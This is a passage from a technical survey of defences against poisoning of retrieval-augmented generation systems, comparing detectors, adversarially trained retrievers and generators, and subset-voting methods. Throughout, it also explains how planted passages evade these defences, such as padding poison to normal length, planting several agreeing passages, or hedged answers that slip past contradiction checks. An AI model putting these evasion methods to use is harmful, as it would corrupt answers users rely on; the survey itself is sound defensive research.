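Tan and colleagues tested poison from three attacks: PoisonedRAG; GARAG, which makes small changes to genuine documents; and PRCAP, which alters words so that a passage matches many questions. The detector's recall was between 96% and 99% for all three. However, they do not describe testing it on an attack absent from its training data. For a new attack, they propose building new training data.

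Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, reran RevPRAG on HotpotQA and two similar datasets and found AUROCs of only 71% to 75%. RevPRAG was a rival to their own method, and they counted attacks whether or not they changed the answer, which may explain part of the gap from the original results.

Their own detector, D-SCAN, uses the generator's attention weights. For each retrieved passage, it adds up the attention that the passage receives and divides by the passage's length. It then converts the results into shares $w_k$ that sum to 1 and calculates their entropy,

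$$H = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k,$$

which is highest when all passages receive equal attention. With five equal shares the entropy is 1.61. If one passage receives 60% and the others 10% each, it drops to 1.23. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when the context contained poison, and trained a linear classifier on this and similar features.

In tests of D-SCAN, PoisonedRAG passages replaced two of the five retrieved passages. D-SCAN's AUROC was 83% to 93% with ten sampled answers per question, and 80% to 88% with one. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model used as a detector without training on labelled poison, scored 79% to 85%, so labels added only a few points to the best unlabelled result. But Llama-3.1-8B scored about 53% in the same role, barely above chance, and a defender without known poison would have had no way to tell which model was the better detector.

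Kumar and Sahaym found a more serious problem in the data for D-SCAN. The planted passages had 119 to 162 words, while every clean one had 100. Word count alone separated planted from clean passages with an AUROC of 99.9%, better than D-SCAN. D-SCAN's results therefore don't establish that attention reveals poison.

Other recent detectors do not need access to the generator's internals. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* describes a classifier that uses activations from the model that reorders the retrieved passages. It checks whether the passages as a group contain poison, then finds and replaces the suspicious ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for outliers in the hidden states of a separate model and needs no labels or training, but it assumes that most of the retrieved passages are unpoisoned.

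### What a classifier learns from its labels

A classifier uses whatever separates the labelled examples, even if the difference has nothing to do with poisoning. Kumar and Sahaym demonstrated this with a small neural network they trained on poison made from PoisonedRAG's template. Its inputs included each passage's length and embedding, and whether the passage contained the question word for word. In a medical collection, all the poisoned passages contained the question and were shorter than nearly all the clean ones.

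The classifier caught all of this poison. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the planted passages to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words. In a further test, they matched the length and removed the question. The table shows the share of retrieved poison that three versions of the classifier missed.

| Classifier | Original poison | Normal length | Normal length, no question |
|---|---|---|---|
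| Neural network, all features | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Neural network without passage length | 0% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Decision trees, all features | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first network had learned that short passages are poison, so it treated normal length as evidence that a passage was clean. The decision trees had the same labels and features but still recognised the padded passages, probably by the question. When the attacker removed both clues, short length and the question, none of the three filters could recognise the poison, but the retriever fetched only 18% of the planted passages.

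Most of the first network's failure on padded poison came from its cut-off. The network still ranked poison above clean passages most of the time, with an AUROC of 96%. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of clean passages would have missed 28% of the padded poison, while the learned cut-off missed 98.8%. Here, a defender would have done better to set the cut-off using clean passages than to use the one learned from labelled poison.

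Such clues are common in research on RAG defences. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that at least eight used planted passages containing the target question. Another five used poison that stood out by its length or by repeated text.

### Where the labels come from

Labels from real attacks usually come from incidents in which someone notices a wrong answer and investigators trace it to the passages that caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a method for tracing poison to particular characters in the retrieved text. Such labels come only after the attack has done some harm. They miss poison that has worked unnoticed and poison whose target question nobody has asked yet. The labelled passages may also all concern one question, so a classifier could learn the topic instead of the attack.

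Searching for poisoned passages before an incident is slow, as is searching for poison in training data. With 500 planted passages in Natural Questions, experts would have to check the facts in about 5,400 passages to find one. Checking only the passages that the retriever fetches for sensitive questions would take much less work, but would miss attacks on other questions. Experts would also tend to find the clumsier poison, so the filter's training data would lack the best-disguised examples.

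Even an expert who finds a false statement can't be sure that it should be labelled as poison. It may be an honest mistake or out of date, and the text rarely shows who added it or why. Genuine corrections can also be mistaken for poison, because they too contradict older passages. Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether filters can tell poison from genuine corrections.

Synthetic poison avoids these difficulties, and Edemacu, Tan, Ren, Kumar and their colleagues all trained their classifiers on it. But it covers only attacks the defender has thought of, and it can have telltale features, such as a fixed length, that real attacks need not share. The few passages confirmed as poisoned after an incident may therefore be more useful for testing such a classifier than for training it.

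## Training retrievers and generators on synthetic poison

A defender can use labelled poison to train the retriever to rank planted passages lower, or the generator to rely on them less, rather than to train a classifier that screens retrieved passages. This poison is nearly always synthetic, because training takes hundreds or thousands of examples and few defenders have that many real ones.

### Ranking a true passage above its rewrite

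*RAGuard*, the 2026 paper that proposes the leave-one-out filter, also describes how to train a retriever. Each training question comes with a genuine passage containing the answer. A language model rewrites some of these passages as fabrications, contradictions or reasoning traps, as it did to make poison for the paper's classifiers. The retriever then learns from triplets, each made of a question $q$, its genuine passage $d^+$ and another passage $d^-$ that should rank lower. The passage $d^-$ is a poisoned rewrite of $d^+$ in 30% of the triplets and a random clean passage in the rest.

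The loss for each triplet is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; s(q, d^-) - s(q, d^+) + 0.2\big),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage. The loss is zero only when the genuine passage leads by at least 0.2, which is called the margin.

Suppose the question is which disease the human immunodeficiency virus causes, and the genuine passage, about AIDS, has a similarity of 0.80 to it. If a rewrite about syphilis has a similarity of 0.85, it ranks first and the loss is 0.25. If the rewrite's similarity is 0.70, the genuine passage ranks first, but its lead is too small and the loss is 0.10. At 0.55 the loss is zero, and the triplet no longer changes the retriever. A random clean passage might have a similarity of only 0.10, so its loss would be zero from the start. The retriever therefore probably learns mostly from the rewrites.

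As with other synthetic poison, every rewrite is labelled, and the training records include which of the three kinds it is. The defender also needs a correct passage for each question. Benchmarks supply these pairs, but a company's own documents usually don't come with questions.

The task is hard for a retriever because the question doesn't contain the answer. A passage about AIDS and one about syphilis can match the question equally well. To rank the true one higher, the retriever must either store the fact in its weights, which helps only with questions about that fact, or detect some trace that the rewriting model left in the text, which helps only with poison written in a similar way. *RAGuard* warns that the trained retriever may have partly memorised which passages answer the training questions.

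### Whether the trained retriever resists poison

The experiments compare this hardened retriever with an ordinary one, trained with the same settings on clean triplets only. Both start from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model. A question counts as attacked if the retriever's candidates include a poisoned passage. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions for which a poisoned passage outranks the genuine one and misleads the generator. The number of successes in brackets is calculated from the percentages.

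| Poisoning level | Attacked questions | ASR, ordinary retriever | ASR, hardened retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 6.1% (2) | 9.1% (3) |
| 10% | 69 | 10.1% (7) | 7.2% (5) |
| 20% | 139 | 2.9% (4) | 6.5% (9) |
| 30% | 190 | 5.3% (10) | 6.8% (13) |

According to the paper's abstract, the training reduces attack success without eliminating it. But the attack succeeded less often against the hardened retriever at only one of the four levels, where the difference was two questions. Over all four levels, it succeeded 23 times against the ordinary retriever and 30 times against the hardened one. That gap of seven could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that training made things worse. An experiment would need about 2,200 attacked questions for each retriever to reliably detect a drop in the success rate from 7% to 5%.

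The researchers also tested both retrievers on NFCorpus, a medical collection, with 30% poisoning and 2,481 attacked questions. The ASR was 0.8% for the ordinary retriever (about 20 successes) and 0.7% for the hardened one (about 17). Even without an attack, both retrievers placed the right passage in the top five for only about 2% of questions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the training transfers to medicine.

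The tests on Natural Questions were easy for the hardened retriever in that they resembled its training. The ranking results cover all 1,000 questions in the dataset, so the test questions seem to include those used in training. The poison also came from the same three kinds of rewrite. If the training can't lower ASR under these conditions, it is unlikely to do so against unfamiliar poison.

The definition of ASR also leaves out some attacks. A poisoned passage that ranks just below the genuine one still reaches the generator and may mislead it, but wouldn't count as a success. The loss has the same gap because it compares a rewrite only with its own original. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.55 would satisfy the margin in the example above but could still be in the top five if the other passages scored lower.

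The hardened retriever ranked genuine passages better than the ordinary one. On the poisoned collections, it placed the right passage in the top five for about 32% of questions, compared with 26% to 27% for the ordinary retriever. On the clean collection, the figures were 30% and 28%. *RAGuard* attributes the improvement to training on rewrites that resemble real answers. The improvement may have little to do with poison, because the ordinary retriever was trained to reject random passages, which is easy, while the hardened one was trained to reject passages very similar to the right one. Training the ordinary retriever on clean passages that are similarly hard to reject would show whether false content matters. The paper also does not explain why the hardened retriever found more right passages when poison was present than when it wasn't.

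BM25, an older method that ranks passages by matching keywords, needs no training and had a lower ASR than either retriever. Its ASR was zero at the three lower levels and 1.1% at the highest. But it put the right passage in the top five for only 7% of questions, so few people would choose it as a defence.

### Other ways to make a retriever robust

Adversarial training of retrievers is older than RAG poisoning. In 2023, Lupart and Clinchant studied a version based on the fast gradient sign method, which slightly shifts the numbers that represent an input in the direction that most increases the model's loss. The model is then trained on the shifted input. The shift is computed from the model's own gradients, so nobody has to write false passages. However, this training prepares the model for small changes to its input rather than for fluent passages that give false answers. *RAGuard* cites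 this work and a 2019 study by Park and Chang when it warns that adversarially trained retrievers may overfit to the kinds of poison they have seen.

The choice of model may matter more than this kind of training. Many retrievers use encoder-only models such as BERT, which are usually small and take in a whole passage at once. Newer retrievers adapt decoder-only language models, the type behind most chatbots. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types as released, with no extra training on poison.

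They tested two attacks that automatically tune the wording of planted passages. In the white-box attack, the attacker has the target retriever's weights. The newer retrievers resisted this attack better than the encoder-only ones, and larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. The transfer attack, in which the attacker tunes passages on one retriever and uses them against another, mostly failed. These results are reassuring only for tuned passages, because Zou and colleagues found that ordinary disinformation can reach the generator without any tuning.

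Replacing words in a query with synonyms still harmed the newer retrievers' results, and models specialised for complex reasoning often did worse on other kinds of search. A retriever trained for any narrow purpose, including resistance to one kind of poison, may have the same problem.

Li and colleagues then tried to make retrievers more robust directly. They had noticed that how evenly a model's embeddings spread out in different directions helped predict its robustness to typing errors and similar surface changes, so they trained a model to spread its embeddings more evenly. In a separate experiment, they converted a model to process text in both directions. Neither change improved robustness consistently, so training for a property that robust models share doesn't necessarily make a model robust.

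### Training a generator to discount altered passages

Even a good retriever will sometimes fetch false passages, so other researchers train the generator to cope with them. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) do this in *Why So Gullible?* with a method called Discern-and-Answer, which builds on Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). In FiD, an encoder processes the question with each passage separately, and a decoder then writes an answer from all the results.

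Hong and colleagues added a small network, the discriminator, that looks at the encoder's output for each passage and estimates whether somebody has altered it. They trained everything together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}, \qquad L_{bce} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{BCE}\big(p_m, t_m\big).$$

$L_{qa}$ rewards correct answers. In $L_{bce}$, $M$ is the number of passages, $p_m$ is the discriminator's estimate for passage $m$, and $t_m$ is 1 if the passage is altered and 0 if not. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises confident mistakes most. For an altered passage, the loss is 0.11 if the estimate is 0.9 and 1.61 if it is 0.2. $L_{contra}$ compares the altered and original passages for the same question, so that the more numerous originals don't dominate training.

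Every passage in the training data has a poison label, $t_m$. Hong and colleagues expect the training to change the encoder's output so that the decoder gives less weight to altered passages, which the discriminator doesn't delete.

To make the altered passages, they replaced the correct answer with a random name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. They also tested GPT-3.5 as a generator, either asking it to spot altered passages or adding the discriminator's predictions to its prompt. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on 1,830 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question.

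| System | No passages altered | 15% altered | 25% altered | 35% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with discriminator | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, spotting alterations itself | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with discriminator's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The discriminator recovered four to six points of the accuracy FiD lost to altered passages, and it barely reduced accuracy when no passages were altered. Most of the loss remained, however. With 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 with the discriminator answered 28.6% of questions correctly, fewer than the 36.8% it answered correctly without retrieval.

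No discriminator could have recovered all of this loss. Hong and colleagues altered only passages that contained the right answer, so altering 35% of all passages corrupted about three-quarters of the useful ones and probably left some questions with no correct passage. An attacker who instead adds passages to a collection leaves the genuine ones in place, so a defence has more correct passages to draw on.

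With 25% of the passages altered, the discriminator caught 65% of them, and 96% of the passages it flagged were altered, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1%. GPT-3.5 caught 51% and wrongly flagged more than a third of the unaltered passages. Labelled poison clearly helped here, since the small trained discriminator did far better than the much larger GPT-3.5 working from instructions.

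The defender also needed to know how common the poison was. Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of alteration and tested it at the same level. They argue that a defender could estimate the real level by sampling the web. People would have to find the false passages in the sample, and an attacker could change the level afterwards.

### From swapped names to rewritten passages

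Swapping names can leave inconsistencies that a detector could learn to look for. For example, a passage might name Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret in place of Roy Raymond, but still call his wife Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5% of the altered passages they checked, so they built a second dataset, MacNoise, in which a language model rewrites the whole passage to support a different answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the training passages and GPT-4 wrote the test passages.

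The discriminator caught 63% to 69% of the rewritten passages, about as many as before. But FiD's accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1.2 to 2.3 points, or three to six of the 256 questions in this test. GPT-3.5 gained more from the discriminator's verdicts, between 5.5 and 8.6 points, so the benefit of detecting false passages evidently depends on whether the generator uses the verdicts.

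Hong and colleagues trained the discriminator on Natural Questions, but it also worked on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where it raised FiD's accuracy on rewritten passages by 4.7 to 12.2 points. They had seen a similar transfer with swapped names and took it as evidence that the discriminator doesn't use shortcuts. Such transfer makes memorisation unlikely, but a shortcut that exists in both datasets would also transfer.

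A discriminator trained on MacNoise could score well by recognising writing style without detecting anything false. The original passages come from Wikipedia, while a language model wrote all the altered ones and was instructed to use a completely different style. A discriminator that relied on style would also flag an accurate article that somebody had polished with a language model. To measure how much it depends on style, one could have the model rewrite genuine passages without changing the facts and add these to the clean examples. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written data can contain artefacts of this sort.

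Feiteng Fang and colleagues proposed adaptive adversarial training for generators in May 2024. PromptLayer's *Making LLMs Less Gullible* (2024), a summary of their work, describes the usual approach as training on a mix of good and bad information in the hope that the model learns to tell them apart. Their method addresses noise, meaning inaccurate or irrelevant search results. An attacker's passages are harder to deal with because they are meant to be relevant and can all support the same wrong answer.

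### When planted passages are numerous

Kim and colleagues compared Discern-and-Answer with their own filter, RAGDefender. With four planted passages for every clean one on Natural Questions, three attacks succeeded against Discern-and-Answer on 28% to 31% of questions. That success rate is fairly low for so much poison, but accuracy was only about 25%, so at least 44% of replies under the PoisonedRAG attack contained neither the right answer nor the attacker's. With RAGDefender, the attacks succeeded on 3% of questions and accuracy was 73% to 75%.

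The comparison is uneven because Discern-and-Answer works only with its own FiD generator, while Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o for the others. Poison also made up 80% of the passages, far more than the 35% that Hong and colleagues had tested. But an attacker chooses how many passages to plant, and Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when there were only twice as many planted passages as clean ones. On MS-MARCO, attacks that reworded the planted passages succeeded on 38% to 45% of questions.

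InstructRAG (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) failed more abruptly. It has a language model write explanations of how the retrieved passages support an answer, and uses these to teach a generator to ignore unhelpful passages. Jiao and colleagues compared it with an undefended system in their tests of GuardRAG, again with ten retrieved passages. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the reply.

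| Generator and dataset | 3 planted, no defence | 3 planted, InstructRAG | 5 planted, no defence | 5 planted, InstructRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% | 27% | 30% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 22% | 22% | 40% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 22% | 24% | 23% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% | 44% | 77% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 68% | 34% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS-MARCO | 72% | 36% | 87% | 80% |

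With three planted passages, InstructRAG roughly halved the ASR for Llama-2-13B but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. With five, it no longer helped Llama-2-13B much on any dataset, and it made GPT-4o far more vulnerable than it was without a defence. GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 73% undefended to 14% with InstructRAG.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o normally falls back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. If InstructRAG makes it reason explicitly from the passages, it may adopt a wrong answer that half of them share. InstructRAG was designed for passages that are merely unhelpful, and these seldom agree with one another. Jiao and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own filter. They don't say whether they fine-tuned the generators or only put examples in the prompt, so the GPT-4o results may reflect prompting rather than training.

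### Cost, overfitting and the proposed remedies

The best argument for training is speed. A hardened retriever adds no computation to a query, unlike *RAGuard*'s leave-one-out filter. Discern-and-Answer took 1.2 seconds per query in Kim and colleagues' tests. InstructRAG took 1.6 seconds on Jiao and colleagues' hardware, less than the other three defences they timed, including their own, which took 7.7 seconds. However, InstructRAG used about 1,470 tokens per query, over three times as many as Jiao and colleagues' defence.

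Hong and colleagues needed about 80 hours to train their model. Retraining a retriever also changes the embeddings it produces, so the builder normally has to run every stored passage through it again. This is manageable once, but becomes more of a burden if the defender has to repeat it for each new kind of attack.

Hong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a discriminator must be trained on every kind of alteration it has to handle. They trained one discriminator on swapped names, one on rewritten passages and one on both, and tested all three on both kinds of alteration. The jointly trained discriminator handled both, and they concluded that training on all the kinds is necessary. The two kinds are closely related, since each replaces a correct answer in a Wikipedia passage with a wrong one, so poison that works in another way would probably be even harder to handle.

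*RAGuard* suggests but does not test three remedies for overfitting: training on more varied poison, including computer-tuned passages and passages with backdoor triggers; retraining periodically on newly discovered attacks; and mixing questions from several fields.

The joint training by Hong and colleagues comes closest to a test of more varied poison. It showed that one model can learn two kinds of alteration, but it did not show that learning two kinds helps with a third. *RAGuard*'s data would allow a test of this, because each rewrite is labelled by kind. Researchers could train a retriever on fabrications and contradictions and see whether it ranks reasoning traps lower. If variety helps, the retriever should rank the held-out kind lower still as they add other kinds to its training.

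Periodic retraining depends on somebody discovering new attacks, and the system remains exposed until retraining finishes. Deleting the planted passages is probably quicker, so retraining may be worthwhile only if the current retriever or generator fails a test on similar poison.

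## Comparing answers across subsets of the data

A few planted passages can change an answer only if the answer depends heavily on them. A defender can therefore measure how much the answer changes when part of the data is left out, or build the system so that no small part of the data can change the answer. Neither approach requires poison labels or knowledge of what poison looks like, but both usually need extra computation and fail if the attacker controls too much of the data.

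### Leaving out one passage at a time

The leave-one-out filter in *RAGuard*, called the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), measures the effect of each retrieved passage separately. The generator answers the question from all $k$ passages, then answers it $k$ more times, leaving out a different passage each time. ZKIP gives passage $i$ the score

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda \max(0, \Delta H_i).$$

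Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the full answer and the answer without passage $i$, so the first term measures the change in meaning. The term $\Delta H_i$ is how much the generator's uncertainty falls when passage $i$ is removed, estimated from the probabilities the generator assigns to the words of its answer. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the tests. ZKIP deletes the passage with the highest score.

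Suppose three passages answer the question of which disease the human immunodeficiency virus causes. Passages 1 and 3 are genuine and say AIDS, passage 2 is planted and says syphilis, and the generator answers "syphilis" from all three. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Passage left out | Answer | Similarity $s_i$ | Fall in uncertainty $\Delta H_i$ | Score $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
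| 1 (genuine) | Syphilis | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 (planted) | AIDS | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 (genuine) | Syphilis | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

ZKIP deletes passage 2, and the system can return the answer it has already generated without that passage.

On Natural Questions, no attack succeeded against ZKIP with either the ordinary or the hardened retriever. There were 69 attacked questions at 10% poisoning and 190 at 30%. Without ZKIP, only 5% to 10% of these attacks succeeded. The true success rate against ZKIP could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ questions is about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The results are therefore compatible with true rates of up to about 4.3% at 10% poisoning and 1.6% at 30%.

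ZKIP deleted one passage per question, which suited the tests because the attack put at most one planted passage among those retrieved. A defender would have to guess how many of the retrieved passages were planted.

The score also rises for any passage that affects the answer, whether or not it is false. If only one retrieved passage contains the right answer, leaving it out changes the answer most, and ZKIP may delete it. At 30% poisoning with the hardened retriever, the share of questions with the right passage among the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4%, so ZKIP removed the right passage for at least 44 of 1,000 questions. This loss did not occur with the ordinary retriever. The paper measures ranking and attack success but not how often the final answers were correct, so the effect on users is unclear.

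The comparison is also weak against small falsehoods. If a planted passage changes a date by one year, the two answers have nearly the same embedding and the first term is close to zero.

### Two passages with the same falsehood

Suppose the attacker adds a second passage about syphilis to the example, making two genuine passages and two planted ones. The generator answers "syphilis". Leaving out either planted passage leaves two genuine passages and one planted, as before, and the generator still answers "syphilis". Leaving out a genuine passage doesn't change the answer either, so the first term is zero for all four passages.

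Only the uncertainty term remains, and it can be misleading. Removing a genuine passage leaves less evidence against "syphilis", so the generator's uncertainty falls, while removing a planted passage raises it. ZKIP would then give a genuine passage the highest score and delete it.

*RAGuard* acknowledges that ZKIP is "structurally blind" to such groups and proposes repeating the procedure after each deletion. This would help if the first deletion removed a planted passage, but in the example it would remove a genuine one, and the next round could remove the other genuine one. The released code includes a test with two to four planted passages, but the researchers had not measured either version on it. This matters because PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question.

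Leaving out every pair of passages as well would expose two planted passages but not three, and would take ten more runs when $k$ is five.

### Answering from each passage separately

A system can also answer from each passage separately, instead of leaving one out, and combine the answers by vote. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer generated from it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach RobustRAG.

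The vote is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, and an attacker plants two that displace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones. Of the eight genuine passages left, five lead to "AIDS", one to "syphilis" and two to no answer. The two planted passages can raise "syphilis" to three votes, but "AIDS" still wins with five. In general, if the leading answer is ahead by more than $k'$ votes among the remaining genuine passages, adding $k'$ passages cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

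Free text is harder to count, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this:

- It can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and keep those that occur often enough. The generator then answers from these keywords alone, without seeing the passages.
- It can write one joint answer a token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. Each probability is at most 1, so a planted passage has limited influence. If the lead is too small, the system can use the token that the generator would choose without any passages.

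In the tests on short answers, a keyword was kept only if it appeared in at least three answers, or in at least 20% of them if that was fewer. With ten answers, the minimum is two, so a single planted passage can't add a new keyword. If only five passages lead to an answer, the minimum is one and every keyword is kept, including the attacker's, which may be why some attacks still succeed.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them planted. Across two generators and two datasets, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 37% to 80% of questions without a defence and on 3% to 15% with RobustRAG.

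They also calculated "certifiable accuracy", the share of questions that the system is sure to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes in one added passage. For the keyword method, they worked out which keywords the attacker could add or keep out, ran the generator on every possible combination, and counted a question only if all the answers were correct. Certifiable accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA. With short written answers, it was 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. These short-answer figures are roughly half the system's accuracy without an attack.

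This guarantee is unusual because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also lets developers choose settings without known poison, because the calculation needs only clean passages and correct answers. But it describes performance on a benchmark. A user doesn't have the correct answer and can't be sure which passages are clean, so they can't tell whether the guarantee covers their question.

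The guarantee no longer holds when the attacker adds more passages than the calculation allowed for. It falls to zero when five of ten passages are planted, and for many questions it fails with far fewer, because the useful genuine passages have to outnumber the planted ones. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that only 26% of the search results for RealtimeQA questions and 31% of those for Natural Questions contained the correct answer word for word. That is about three passages in ten, so three planted passages would often be enough for a tie.

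Answering from each passage separately also fails when no single passage is enough, as with HotpotQA questions that combine facts from two articles. Xiang and colleagues' method can put several passages in each group, which usually improves accuracy when there is no attack. But this leaves fewer groups to vote, and one planted passage corrupts its whole group.

### Finding the largest group that agrees

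ReliabilityRAG, the method of Shen and colleagues, also begins with separate answers, but uses them to choose passages:

1. The generator answers from each passage alone. Passages that lead to "I don't know" drop out.
2. A smaller model judges whether each pair of answers contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
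4. The generator answers from the full text of the passages in that set.

If three of five passages lead to "AIDS" and two to "syphilis", the largest set is the three that lead to "AIDS". For longer answers, keeping the full text works better than keeping only keywords. When GPT-4o graded biographies that Llama 3.2 wrote without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 out of 100 and the keyword version of RobustRAG scored 56.

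The next table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA with ten passages. The attack replaces either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked passage with false statements.

| Generator and defence | No attack | First passage replaced | Tenth passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
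| GPT-4o-mini, none | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in every case and lost almost no accuracy without an attack.

Shen and colleagues prove that if the smaller model never errs and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the largest set consists of exactly the genuine passages. The genuine passages all agree with one another, and any set with a planted passage has to exclude all of them, which makes it smaller.

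The other guarantee allows for errors. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the chance of choosing a planted one shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,2.718\,m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of genuine passages, $\epsilon_1$ is how often the model reports a contradiction between two genuine answers, and $\epsilon_2$ is how often it misses one between a genuine answer and a planted one. The constant $\mu$ lies between 0 and ½, and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. For 20 passages, four of them planted, with $\mu$ at ¼ and $\delta$ close to zero, the model can miss about a quarter of the real contradictions, but it can report a false one in fewer than 1.6% of genuine pairs. The second limit is strict because honest sources often differ in detail or date. The model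 was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores don't translate directly into $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, but they give little reason to assume that the model meets the requirement.

In simulations, the method tolerated higher error rates. With 5% false contradictions and 20% to 40% missed ones, planted passages rarely entered the largest set until they made up about three of ten passages, or seven of 20.

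Both the proof and the simulations assume that the model's errors are independent, and an attacker can try to make them coincide. Shen and colleagues found that the model rarely classifies "A" and "A or B" as contradictory. A planted passage that makes the generator answer "AIDS or syphilis" could therefore seem to agree with every genuine passage.

For larger collections of results, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, favouring higher-ranked ones, and looks for agreement among the answers each pair produces. In the main tests, the highest-ranked passage had about a 10% chance of being selected at each draw, and the lowest-ranked about 0.06%. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, a prompt-injection attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the malicious passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

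This trust in rank makes sense for a search engine whose operators have spent two decades fighting manipulated results, but less for a plain embedding retriever, since PoisonedRAG writes its passages to rank near the top. Xiang and colleagues chose not to use rank for this reason.

### From three planted passages to five

Jiao and colleagues compared both methods with InstructRAG, which they tested with three and five planted passages. The table gives the attack success rates.

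| Generator and dataset | No defence, 3 → 5 planted | RobustRAG, 3 → 5 planted | ReliabilityRAG, 3 → 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% → 30% | 30% → 33% | 16% → 46% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 22% → 40% | 24% → 30% | 14% → 37% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 22% → 23% | 27% → 37% | 20% → 40% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% → 77% | 33% → 62% | 18% → 48% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 68% → 80% | 30% → 76% | 14% → 30% |
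| Llama-2-13B, MS-MARCO | 72% → 87% | 20% → 72% | 12% → 42% |

With three planted passages, ReliabilityRAG kept the attack success rate between 12% and 20%, while RobustRAG helped Llama-2-13B but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. With five planted passages, neither method's guarantee applies, and the attack succeeded against ReliabilityRAG on 30% to 48% of questions. GuardRAG, a clustering filter proposed in the same paper as these tests, kept the rate at 12% or below throughout, but this attack produces the tight clusters that GuardRAG is designed to detect.

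With GPT-4o and five planted passages, ReliabilityRAG did worse than no defence on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, probably because planted passages that agree with each other can form the largest consistent set. ReliabilityRAG then deletes the genuine passages that contradict them, which removes evidence that might have led GPT-4o to the right answer.

### Splitting documents and masking words

A defender can also compare subsets of a single document before the generator runs. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this with the retriever, which is usually much smaller than the generator.

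RAGPart cuts each document into $N$ fragments and embeds each fragment. It then takes every combination of a fixed number of fragments and averages the embeddings within each combination. For example, three fragments taken two at a time give each document three averaged embeddings. The retriever makes a separate list of top documents for each combination, and RAGPart keeps the documents that appear on the most lists.

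This works because fragments of an ordinary document tend to have embeddings similar to the whole document's. If an attacker has added a tuned string to make an irrelevant document match the question, the string affects only the fragments that contain it, and averaging dilutes its effect. Joining the fragments' text before embedding would work less well because the string could dominate the joint embedding.

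RAGMask starts with more documents than it needs and hides a few tokens at a time in each. If hiding them lowers the document's similarity to the question by at least a set amount, RAGMask keeps them hidden. It then reranks the masked documents. A 100-token document masked five tokens at a time needs 20 extra embeddings, so ten documents need 200 per query. This is feasible because the embedding model is small and can process them in parallel.

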